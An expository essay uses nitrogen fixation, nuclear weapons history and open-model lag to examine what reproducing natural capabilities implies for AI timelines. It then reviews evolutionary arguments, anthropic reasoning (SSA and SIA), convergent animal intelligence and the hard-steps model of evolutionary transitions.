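# Reproducing a capability seen in nature, and what it implies for forecasting machine intelligence

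## Observing, understanding and reproducing a capability

People have often built machines to do what living things already did. Birds flew for more than a hundred million years before the first aircraft, and soil bacteria turned nitrogen from the air into plant food long before any factory did. Artificial intelligence has a similar natural example in the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Several well-known forecasts of machine intelligence start from that fact, but people disagree about how much a forecaster can infer from it. Seeing a bird fly shows that flight is possible, but not how a wing works, whether anyone can build one with the tools they have, or how many years the attempt will take.

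Nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas into compounds that plants can absorb, is a convenient case for considering these questions separately because we have dates and energy figures for both the natural and industrial versions.

### The case of nitrogen

Nitrogen makes up 78% of the atmosphere, but few reactions break the triple bond that holds the two atoms of each molecule together. In 1838 the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Boussingault presented evidence that clover gained more nitrogen than manure could account for, according to *Soil Microbial Resources for Improving Fertilizers Efficiency*. The English chemist Henry Gilbert then grew plants in sterilised, enclosed conditions and concluded in 1861 that they could not use nitrogen from the air. On 20 September 1886 Hermann Hellriegel told a scientific meeting in Berlin that legumes do get nitrogen from the air, through microbes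 in nodules on their roots. Gilbert was right that plants cannot fix nitrogen themselves, but his sterilising had removed the microbes that fix it for legumes. In 1888 Martinus Beijerinck isolated one of these bacteria, according to *Exploiting Biological Nitrogen Fixation*.

Chemists had been trying to make ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, since 1795. Fritz Haber reported in 1905 that an iron catalyst at 1,000 °C produced only small amounts, and he stopped working on the problem. He resumed in 1907, and by 1909 he had a high-pressure benchtop apparatus that produced about 250 millilitres of liquid ammonia every two hours. Carl Bosch enlarged the process for the chemical company BASF, which opened the first plant at Oppau in 1913. Haber's synthesis came 23 years after Hellriegel's announcement, and the factory opened four years later.

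The bacteria make ammonia with an enzyme, nitrogenase, under very different conditions from those of the Haber-Bosch process. Chen, Crooks and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Fossil-Fuel-Driven Nitrogen Transformations*, report that Haber-Bosch runs at about 700 K (430 °C) and 100 atmospheres. *Bio-Inspired Photocatalytic Nitrogen Fixation* gives 400–500 °C and 150–300 bar, with an energy use of 8–12 megawatt-hours per tonne of ammonia. Rapson and Wood (2022), in *Analysis of the Ammonia Production Rates by Nitrogenase*, put the enzyme's energy use at 13 gigajoules per tonne or more, supplied as ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy.

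| | Haber-Bosch process | Nitrogenase |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 400–500 °C | that of the surroundings |
| Pressure | about 100–300 atmospheres | about 1 atmosphere |
| Energy per tonne of ammonia | 29–43 GJ | at least 13 GJ as ATP, plus a supply of electrons |
| Source of hydrogen | mostly natural gas | hydrogen ions in the cell's water |

A *capability* is something a system can do, such as turning nitrogen gas into ammonia, regardless of how it does it. A *mechanism* is the set of parts and processes that produces a capability. In the factory, nitrogen molecules split on a hot iron surface, where their atoms pick up hydrogen. In the bacterium, electrons and hydrogen ions collect step by step on a small cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon until it can bind a nitrogen molecule. An *existence proof*, such as Hellriegel's nodules, is an actual instance of a capability,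 which shows that the capability is physically possible. *Functional reproduction* means building something that achieves the same result by any mechanism, as Haber and Bosch did. *Mechanistic reproduction* means achieving the result the way nature does. Chemists have so far produced only laboratory imitations of the bacterium's mechanism.

The factories ran for decades before Gerhard Ertl worked out what happens on the iron surface. *Nitrogen becomes artificial fertilizer*, a page from the Nobel Prize organisation, credits his work with explaining the reaction. The enzyme was still only partly understood in 2018, when Chen and colleagues listed large gaps, including how ATP drives the electrons and what the carbon atom at the centre of the cluster does.

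The bacteria probably did not inspire the factory. Attempts at synthesis began ninety years before anyone knew what the nodules did, and Haber's confidence came from measurements of chemical equilibrium, which give the proportion of ammonia that a mixture can reach at a given temperature and pressure. The natural example had more influence later, on the harder problem of making ammonia under mild conditions. Chemists raced to solve this problem after biochemists discovered nitrogenase, and Chen and colleagues write that England and Russia set up whole institutes for the purpose in the late 1960s.

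### Four standards of reproduction

Whether engineers have reproduced nitrogen fixation depends on what they had to match.

If reproducing nitrogen fixation means getting the same result, chemists did it on the bench in 1909 and at industrial scale in 1913. Industrial output has since far exceeded nature's. *Investigating the Molybdenum Nitrogenase Mechanistic Cycle Using Spectroelectrochemistry* attributes about 65% of the world's ammonia to the industrial process and about 32% to microbes, with lightning supplying the rest. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that around half the nitrogen atoms in a human body today have passed through a Haber-Bosch plant.

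*Same efficiency* is an unclear standard because the comparison depends on which energy inputs are counted. *Catalyst screening for electrochemical ammonia synthesis* sets 244 kilojoules per mole for the enzyme against 520 for the factory and concludes that biology is far more efficient. But the 244 counts only the ATP. The enzyme, nitrogenase, also uses eight electrons for every nitrogen molecule, and the cell has to get them by breaking down food. The factory's figure includes the hydrogen that supplies its electrons, and making that hydrogen accounts for the largest part of the energy used. Eight electrons are equivalent to four molecules of hydrogen. Counted at the heat hydrogen gives when it burns, they add about 28 GJ per tonne of ammonia, which brings the enzyme's total to about 41 GJ. One of those four molecules comes out again as gas, and a cell that recovered all of it would still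 use about 34 GJ. Both totals fall inside the factory's range of 29–43 GJ. On this accounting the two are roughly equal in efficiency, and the enzyme's apparent twofold advantage comes from leaving out the energy in its electrons.

Chemists can partly meet the standard of *same operating conditions* in a flask, but no fertiliser plant uses their methods. The reaction slightly favours ammonia even at room temperature, but it is extremely slow without a good catalyst. Chen and colleagues describe iron compounds, modelled partly on the enzyme's cluster, that make ammonia at 200 K, far colder than any soil. These compounds need a strong acid and an aggressive reducing agent, and the best had yielded 84 molecules of ammonia for each iron atom by 2018. *Catalytic nitrogen fixation using visible light energy* describes a later molybdenum catalyst that takes its hydrogen from water but consumes samarium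 diiodide, a costly reagent. Electrochemical cells have done worse. One at 353 K put only 0.83% of its current into making ammonia.

Reproducing a capability with the *same breadth* means matching the whole range of what the natural system does. A root nodule makes small amounts of ammonia where the plant needs it, using sugar from the plant, and the bacteria inside repair and copy themselves. A typical Haber-Bosch plant makes 1,500 to 2,000 tonnes a day and needs gas, capital and roads. East Africa had no large Haber-Bosch plant in 2018. Plant biologists have spent decades trying to give cereals the ability to fix their own nitrogen, and Geurts and Radutoiu (2025), in *Self-fertilizing crops*, still call the challenge "substantial but not insurmountable". Such cereals would still use the bacterial enzyme, so success would not show whether anyone could design a substitute.

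A historian can correctly date the reproduction of nitrogen fixation to 1909 or 1913, or say that it has not happened yet, depending on what counts as reproducing it. Arguments about flight are ambiguous in the same way, because an airliner flies faster and carries more than any bird but cannot feed itself or lay eggs. A prediction that machines will "match" a natural ability has no definite meaning until the forecaster picks a standard.

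### Three kinds of difficulty

"Hard to build" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the effort of finding a design that works, the resources needed to run the design each time, or the calendar time that passes until someone succeeds. A capability can be hard to build in one of these senses but not in the others.

Finding a workable ammonia process took a great deal of research. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) recalled about 25 years of high-pressure research that had occupied hundreds of scientists, though it covered more products than ammonia. Anyone who built a plant afterwards could skip most of that search but still needed the energy to run the process. Ammonia production uses 1–2% of the world's energy supply every year.

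The calendar time needed to reproduce a capability depends on much besides difficulty. Haber did not work on ammonia between 1905 and 1907, and he returned to it because of a scientific rivalry with Walther Nernst. Demand for nitrogen compounds was also growing, and by 1898 chemists including William Crookes were warning that supply would fall short. When Haber offered his process to BASF, the firm's director of research objected that it needed a hundred atmospheres, when a vessel at seven had exploded the day before. Bosch, who had worked in metallurgy, thought the steel industry could supply what they needed. With worse steel, the same chemical discovery would have taken longer to reach industrial production.

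Nature's part in this comparison needs more care because nobody designed nitrogenase. Evolution is a search by variation and selection. Organisms copy their genes with occasional errors, a few of those errors change how many offspring an organism leaves, and the versions that leave more become common. Over enough generations, this process can assemble an elaborate enzyme, provided that the organisms at each stage survive and reproduce. It has no target and does not save variations because they might be useful later. *Nitrogen fixation in microbial biotechnology* points to isotope evidence that the molybdenum form of the enzyme originated about 3.2 billion years ago, more than a billion years after the Earth formed. That elapsed time is a poor measure of the effort needed to find the design. Vast numbers of microbes were varying in parallel, so the search may have been larger than the years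 suggest. But for much of the period there may have been little advantage in fixing nitrogen, in which case hardly any of that variation counted as searching for it.

For computer systems, the computation used to find a design and to run it can be measured in the same unit, the FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. Totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, a little over one order of magnitude more. Training counts as part of finding a design because it sets the model's internal numbers. Each answer the model then gives takes far less computation,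 which counts as running it. A training total leaves out the failed experiments and years of research that led up to the run, so it understates what it took to find the design.

### Natural and artificial existence proofs

A working machine is also an existence proof, and a more informative one than an organism. Both show that a capability is physically possible, but the machine also shows that engineers can achieve it with known tools and materials. A chemist in 1886 could not have learned this from Hellriegel's nodules, but every chemical company in the world could learn it from the Oppau plant.

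The atomic bomb is the usual example. The United States used two in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, sooner than American officials had expected. According to the Nuclear Museum, the remaining secrets were the bomb's specifications, materials and inner workings, which any determined and well-funded government could have worked out in time.

But four years is a poor measure of how long it takes to repeat a feat after only seeing it done. The Soviet effort began before Hiroshima. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The New York Review of Books describes how the physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed by April 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear physics, inferred a secret project and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist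 at Los Alamos, also passed on detailed descriptions of the design, and Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls the 1949 device a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The National Security Archive estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. If that is about right, Soviet physicists who knew only that the bomb worked would have needed five or six years after Hiroshima.

The hydrogen bomb shows more clearly the difference between knowing that a device works and knowing how to build it. American physicists had a workable design by the spring of 1951 and tested a device on 1 November 1952. Fuchs had given the Soviets information about this bomb too, but it described an early American scheme that did not work. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that Soviet scientists worked on that scheme until early 1954 and only then found the equivalent of the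 American solution. They had already exploded a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, using a different design of their own. The American test made their work more urgent but, according to Holloway, taught the designers nothing of interest. Fuchs had also passed on one idea that later proved central, but for years neither side recognised its use.

AI developers now follow one another at much shorter intervals. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while those of a closed model stay on its developer's servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* argues that public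 benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Because these estimates differ, it is safer to describe the lag as several months.

Published methods and copying help to explain why open models match closed ones so soon. Developers of open models read the same research papers as their rivals, use similar chips, and can train on text that closed models have written. They were also well into their own projects when each closed model appeared, so the lag shows only how far behind they were, and starting from nothing would take far longer. Following can also take less compute. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148 with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 some months earlier with an estimated ten times as much. Chemists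 who study nitrogenase have no rival's papers to read and no earlier engineer's choice of tools to imitate. The interval between one laboratory and the next is therefore weak evidence about how long the first laboratory will need to reproduce a capability seen in nature.

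## What the evolution of intelligence shows about its difficulty

The first laboratory to attempt human-level AI has only one working example to study, the human brain, which evolution produced without a designer. Some writers make an *evolutionary argument* that, because evolution produced human intelligence, it cannot be very hard to build and engineers can probably produce it too. The brain's existence proves only the weaker claim that general intelligence is physically possible.

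### The argument and its premises

The roboticist Moravec gave an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He reasoned that evolution and technology face the same constraint, since both must search among many possible designs, and both save effort by building large designs from smaller parts that already work. He concluded that if something exists in nature, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated long before people managed it. He also thought that the computers of his day were about a million times too slow for human-level performance, that the industry could close this gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow in the next decade. Human equivalence did not arrive in the 1980s. The argument from nature does not imply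 a date, so Moravec's timing depended entirely on his estimate of the computing power needed.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in a file bearing the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes that estimate. It argues that even a billion times the processing power of 1976 might not be enough with the ideas researchers had then. It adds that evolution could not reach every possible design, so the fact that animals think with neurons does not prove that machines must.

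The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more exact form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and non-miraculously.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using their abilities. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he thought AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

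Chalmers added the words "mechanically and non-miraculously" to deal with the objection that evolution produced intelligence only through enormous luck, which engineers could not count on. Anyone who believes this now has to reject the first premise. The change makes the argument clearer, but it also makes the first premise much harder to check, because the fact that human intelligence evolved does not show that it evolved without extraordinary luck.

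In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made the claim about luck a separate premise. Their target, a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, was also higher than Chalmers's. They then distinguished two arguments that earlier writers had treated as one.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
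|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| Premise 2 | If so, human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce | The same |
| Premise 3 | What was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant natural selection on a human timescale |
| Premise 4 | Engineers will before long do what is not extremely difficult | None needed |

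An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies candidate designs with variations and keeps the ones that score best. The argument that relies on such programs is the more concrete of the two, but Shulman and Bostrom doubted its third premise. By their figures, a straightforward rerun of evolution would need far more computing power than another century of hardware progress could supply. The argument from problem difficulty avoids this calculation because it doesn't specify what method engineers would use, but it still depends on premise 2, as the evolutionary argument does.

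### From what evolution did to what engineers can do

Intelligence might be very hard to engineer even if it was not hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty depends on optimism about engineers, which must be supported by evidence from outside evolution. A sufficiently optimistic forecaster does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would think engineers likely to solve even problems that evolution could not. The argument therefore matters most to a more moderate forecaster, who thinks engineers usually do at least as well as evolution but would not expect them to succeed where evolution needed extraordinary luck.

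In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's effort as an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. Evolution has large populations and many generations, but it can only explore improvements close to what already exists. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory and plan ahead. They have made fire, supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, all of which Shulman counts as relatively hard for evolution.

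These examples show that engineers can do things evolution could not, but the argument requires that they can do whatever evolution did, and their record on that is mixed. Chemists, for instance, have still made only laboratory imitations of the enzyme bacteria use to fix nitrogen. Natural processes can also depend on conditions that engineers cannot reproduce, as fusion in the Sun depends on its enormous mass. Shulman himself acknowledges that the advantage of intelligent search may vary between problems.

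There are reasons to think evolution produced intelligence inefficiently. Selection did not favor intelligence for its own sake. Cleverer animals often need more food or mature more slowly, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection was driven by unrelated competition, such as that between immune systems and parasites, and that populations keep producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select directly for reasoning ability and avoid most of this waste. Evolution did have the advantage of testing organisms in a complete physical world, which an engineer would have to simulate or replace with something simpler.

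All of this assumes that the history of one planet fairly measures the effort evolution needed. If intelligence evolves on only one in a trillion planets with life, the effort behind one success includes all the planets where intelligence never evolved, and the upper bound is a trillion times higher.

### What an existence proof adds

A small calculation shows how much a forecaster can learn from the fact that human intelligence exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before considering this fact the forecaster gives a 30% probability that evolution cannot produce human-level intelligence, 20% that it can do so easily, and 50% that it can do so only with great difficulty.

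The forecaster then takes into account that human intelligence did evolve, which rules out the first possibility. Scaling the remaining 70 percentage points up to 100 raises "easy" from 20% to 20/70, or about 29%, and "hard" from 50% to 50/70, or about 71%. The ratio between them stays at 2 to 5.

The ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "hard" stays the same because both hypotheses make the observation equally likely. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities, evidence changes the ratio between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, a person who looks into the history of their own species is certain to find that it evolved. The observation rules out "impossible", under which it had a probability of zero.

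Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme cases. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life, and under *Hard Intelligence* it develops on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose a visitor picked a planet at random from all those with life and found intelligent animals on it. The visitor could safely dismiss Hard Intelligence, because the discovery would be almost impossible under that hypothesis and unremarkable under the other. Humans cannot rule it out the same way by observing that intelligence evolved on Earth, because they could not have evolved on a planet where it failed to appear.

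This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some outcomes produce observers. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligent life evolves on nearly every planet or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar, the ability of bats and dolphins to locate things by echo. Intelligent observers could live on a planet where no animal had sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most observers would live on such planets, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not. Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example. Suppose sonar is found on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Once people see that Earth has sonar, the 100% hypothesis becomes a hundred times as likely as the other.

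Flight is like sonar in this respect. People could presumably have evolved on a planet without birds, bats or flying insects, so the existence of these animals suggests that wings are not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Moravec's analogy holds for possibility, since the bird and the brain both show that something can exist. It doesn't extend to difficulty, because people could not have been here to consider the question unless intelligence had evolved, however hard that was.

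### Two ways of reasoning from one's own existence

The claim that "easy" and "hard" predict the observation equally well is controversial. It depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Philosophers have two leading answers, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, you cannot contact anyone else, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten.

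Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, here everyone whom God created. Before you see your room number, you learn nothing from existing, since there would be people either way, so the probability of heads stays at one half. If you then see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails.

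The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so under SIA tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the number. Seeing the number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, which makes the two equally likely again.

| Probability of heads | SSA | SSA with SIA |
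|---|---|---|
| Before you see the room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you see that it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

The first row, where all you know is that you exist, is the important one for the evolution of intelligence. If the reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", all its members live on planets where intelligence evolved, in both of Shulman and Bostrom's cases. Under SSA, the fact that humans evolved therefore does not by itself favour either case, and the ratio in the invented example stays at 2 to 5.

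If intelligence is non-hard, about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets produce observers like us, so SIA multiplies the odds of non-hard intelligence by the same factor. Even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, this factor would far outweigh it. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore grant premise 2 with almost no evidence from the fossil record.

Many people find this too easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that if we initially give any nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us, SIA also makes us certain that it does. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that SIA would support any bizarre theory that posits enough observers, such as one in which every planet has vast numbers of copies on "other planes". One reader in a LessWrong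 thread on *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replied that the problem in the infinite case is careless use of infinity and that SIA itself is sound. That reply does not help with theories that posit a very large but finite number of observers.

SSA also has a weakness, because its results depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in God's Coin Toss contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads. SIA removes this dependence, because widening the class raises a hypothesis's probability by adding members and lowers it by exactly as much by making each member's situation less typical.

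Even SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared late in the Earth's history and see no sign of aliens, and fewer civilisations would share those observations if intelligence always arose quickly. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

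Neither assumption has won general acceptance. A forecaster who accepts only SSA has to look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Biologists can offer two kinds: the intelligence of other animals and the dates of major events in evolution.

### Intelligence in other animals

Observers can exist only if intelligence evolved in their own ancestors. This selection effect cannot explain why the same ability also evolved independently in other branches of life, a pattern biologists call convergent evolution.

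The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. From that starting point, octopuses evolved a large central nervous system, with more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have. They can remember, signal visually and use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus tries to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After many failures and retreats to its den, it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

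Crows and ravens last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec notes that advanced learning depends on the cortex in mammals but on other forebrain regions in birds. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror. *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence* (Roth, 2015) adds parrots, whales and dolphins, some fish and several groups of insects to the list.

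This evidence removes some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, such as complex learning or tool use being the great barrier. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example had put 10 of the 50 points for "hard" on a barrier somewhere between the wormlike ancestor and a crow. If convergent evolution rules out that barrier, 40 points for "hard" remain against 20 for "easy", and the probability of "easy" rises from 29% to 33%. How far it rises in practice depends on how much of the forecaster's doubt concerned that stretch of evolution.

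Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus or a crow may think in a way that cannot be extended to human-level reasoning, just as a program that beats people at chess may be useless for anything else. All these animals also inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have required extraordinary luck. Eyes developed separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. The ancestor of octopuses and humans might similarly have had some equally important but less visible feature that made large brains possible later.

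The extinction of the dinosaurs may also have opened the way for larger brains in land animals. If so, crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as primates, and they are weaker evidence than they seem that intelligence evolves easily. This objection applies less clearly to octopuses, which live in the sea.

Finally, no other animal has reached human-level intelligence, so there could still be a barrier just above the level of crows and chimpanzees. But most civilisations would find themselves alone on their planet even if that last stretch were easy, because the first species with advanced technology tends to occupy the niche that others might have evolved into. Humans have outlived all their closest relatives. The research group AI Impacts proposes looking for a barrier near primates by comparing them closely with birds, the only other living group whose brains have grown to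 a similar number of neurons.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a less encouraging conclusion from when humans appeared. He compared three lengths of time: how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth, how long the Earth can support life, and how long intelligence would take on average if a planet had unlimited time. The first two are roughly known and surprisingly close. Intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve, and by current estimates the Earth will stay habitable for somewhat more than another one billion years before the brightening Sun ends life here.

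Nobody knows how long intelligence takes to evolve on average. Carter argued that if it took much less time than a planet stays habitable, it should have appeared much earlier on Earth. If it took about as long, the pace of biology would match the lifetime of a star, which he thought an unlikely coincidence because the two depend on unrelated processes. The remaining possibility is that intelligence takes much longer on average than planets stay habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would often do so near the end of their habitable period. That fits what humans observe, so Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

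To explain the rarity, he supposed that evolution had to pass through a few *hard steps*, transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. Proposed examples include the origins of life and of complex cells.

The hard steps in evolution can't be identified by looking for the transitions that took longest. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) explains why with an example about locks. Someone has to open five combination locks by random guessing, without remembering which guesses have failed. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Now suppose that many people try, that each has one hour to open all five in order, and that you hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success the times might be about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks opened quickly, but the other three took almost equal times, although the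 hardest normally takes a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three. Even a lock that normally took a million years would open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

If a hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is about λ*t*. For *n* hard steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is about λ₁λ₂…λₙ*t*ⁿ/*n*!. Among planets that complete every step within their habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is the chance for *t* divided by the chance for *T*. The λs and the *n*! cancel, which leaves (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

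Because the λs cancel, the formula does not require knowing how hard each step was. For the same reason, the dates cannot show whether a step normally takes ten billion years or ten trillion.

The dates do contain information about the number of hard steps. If 4.5 billion years have been used so far and 1.1 billion remain, *T* is 5.6 billion years. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 0.216. This is the source of the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom give for Hanson's model. Since about one successful planet in five would finish this early, the dates don't rule out seven steps. The same formula gives 42% for four steps, 7% for twelve, about 1% for twenty and about three in ten billion for a hundred.

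We can also estimate the number of hard steps from the habitable time that remains after the last one. On average, *n* hard steps leave a final gap of *T*/(*n* + 1), so a gap of 1.1 billion years out of 5.6 billion corresponds to about four steps. Carter originally thought there were only one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for about as long as the Sun burned steadily. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), used the shorter modern estimate and raised the number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite other studies with a best fit of four steps and an upper limit of about twelve.

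Shulman and Bostrom conclude, with high confidence, that at most one hard step separates humans from the ancestor they shared with chimpanzees about six million years ago. This is the most useful result for AI. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence. In the model, the other six occur at random times over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last six million is about 6 × 0.006/4.5, or 0.8%.

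### Is a small number of hard steps good news?

A participant in the LessWrong thread asked why a limit on the number of hard steps should make anyone more optimistic about AI, since each step could still be extremely hard. The reply was that people might otherwise have taken seriously the idea that human intelligence needed hundreds of separate strokes of luck, for example in the design of the brain. The model makes those scenarios very unlikely. A limit would also leave engineers with fewer difficult innovations to reproduce.

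The participant then pointed out that the model also counts against a long series of easy steps. The reply was that intelligence is probably rare, for Carter's reasons and because no aliens are visible, but that engineers can get round a few barriers more easily than many. This defence is fair but limited, because a single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is compatible with every date in the fossil record. If that step gave humans their general intelligence, a limit on the number of barriers gives little reason to expect that engineers can get round it.

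Another participant objected that the model treats each step as permanent, although mass extinctions have repeatedly destroyed large parts of life on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom write that if disasters can undo a step, the planets that succeed will tend to be those that completed the vulnerable steps quickly, before the next disaster, and Carter's formula will undercount the hard steps. They expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of disaster, because more time also means more chances to succeed. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall later extended the model to include such setbacks in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*.

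### Recent work on rarity

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a full Bayesian calculation. They fixed a list of transitions and estimated how long each would normally take, whereas earlier authors had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Their fullest version has four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. For each one, they began by giving the same probability to every order of magnitude of waiting time from minutes to 10¹⁹ years.

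The dates made fast transitions very unlikely. In the version with four transitions, the starting assumptions gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Including the dates reduced this to 0.03%. The dates did not make very slow transitions less likely, because observers would see them completed in time however slow they normally were.

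The team acknowledge that the dates cannot distinguish slow transitions from extremely slow ones, so their estimate of how rare intelligence is depends on their starting assumptions. They therefore calculated what it would take to reverse the conclusion. To give even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving, a forecaster who assumes three transitions would have to rule out waiting times above about 40 billion years. The team consider that limit unreasonably low, given how little is known about how the transitions happened.

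Their own example of protein folding shows how uncertain these limits are. A protein of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and a random search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences whose energy guides them towards the right shape. The team use the example to show how slow a transition could be where nothing guides the search, as before life began. But where selection can reward each small improvement, counting the possibilities greatly exaggerates the difficulty. It is disputed whether human intelligence evolved that way.

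Evidence that a transition happened twice independently would be much stronger than evidence that it happened earlier. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so evolving it cannot be extraordinarily hard. The team acknowledge that adopting SIA would also undermine the result, but they leave whether SIA is right outside their study.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reject the starting point of Carter's argument. Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues suggest that the environment caused the delay. The early Earth could not support humans or some of the earlier stages in their evolution. Complex cells and animals had to wait for changes in the global environment, which took place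 on geological timescales. Once conditions allowed a transition, it might have followed fairly reliably. On this account, humans arrived late because the Earth became able to support them only late in its history.

Mills and colleagues concede that the evidence fits the hard-steps model quite well. Their five candidate hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which agrees with the model's prediction that hard steps will be roughly evenly spaced. But they argue that a transition can be unique for reasons other than improbability. For instance, several lineages may have made it and all but one died out. They claim to offer an alternative that researchers can test, not to have refuted Carter.

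Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. In one version of their model, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen reached modern levels about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until there were vertebrates on land. These constraints made fast transitions more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60% probability to cases where intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. They also argue that environmental explanations of the delays must account for each transition separately, and that chance is the simpler explanation.

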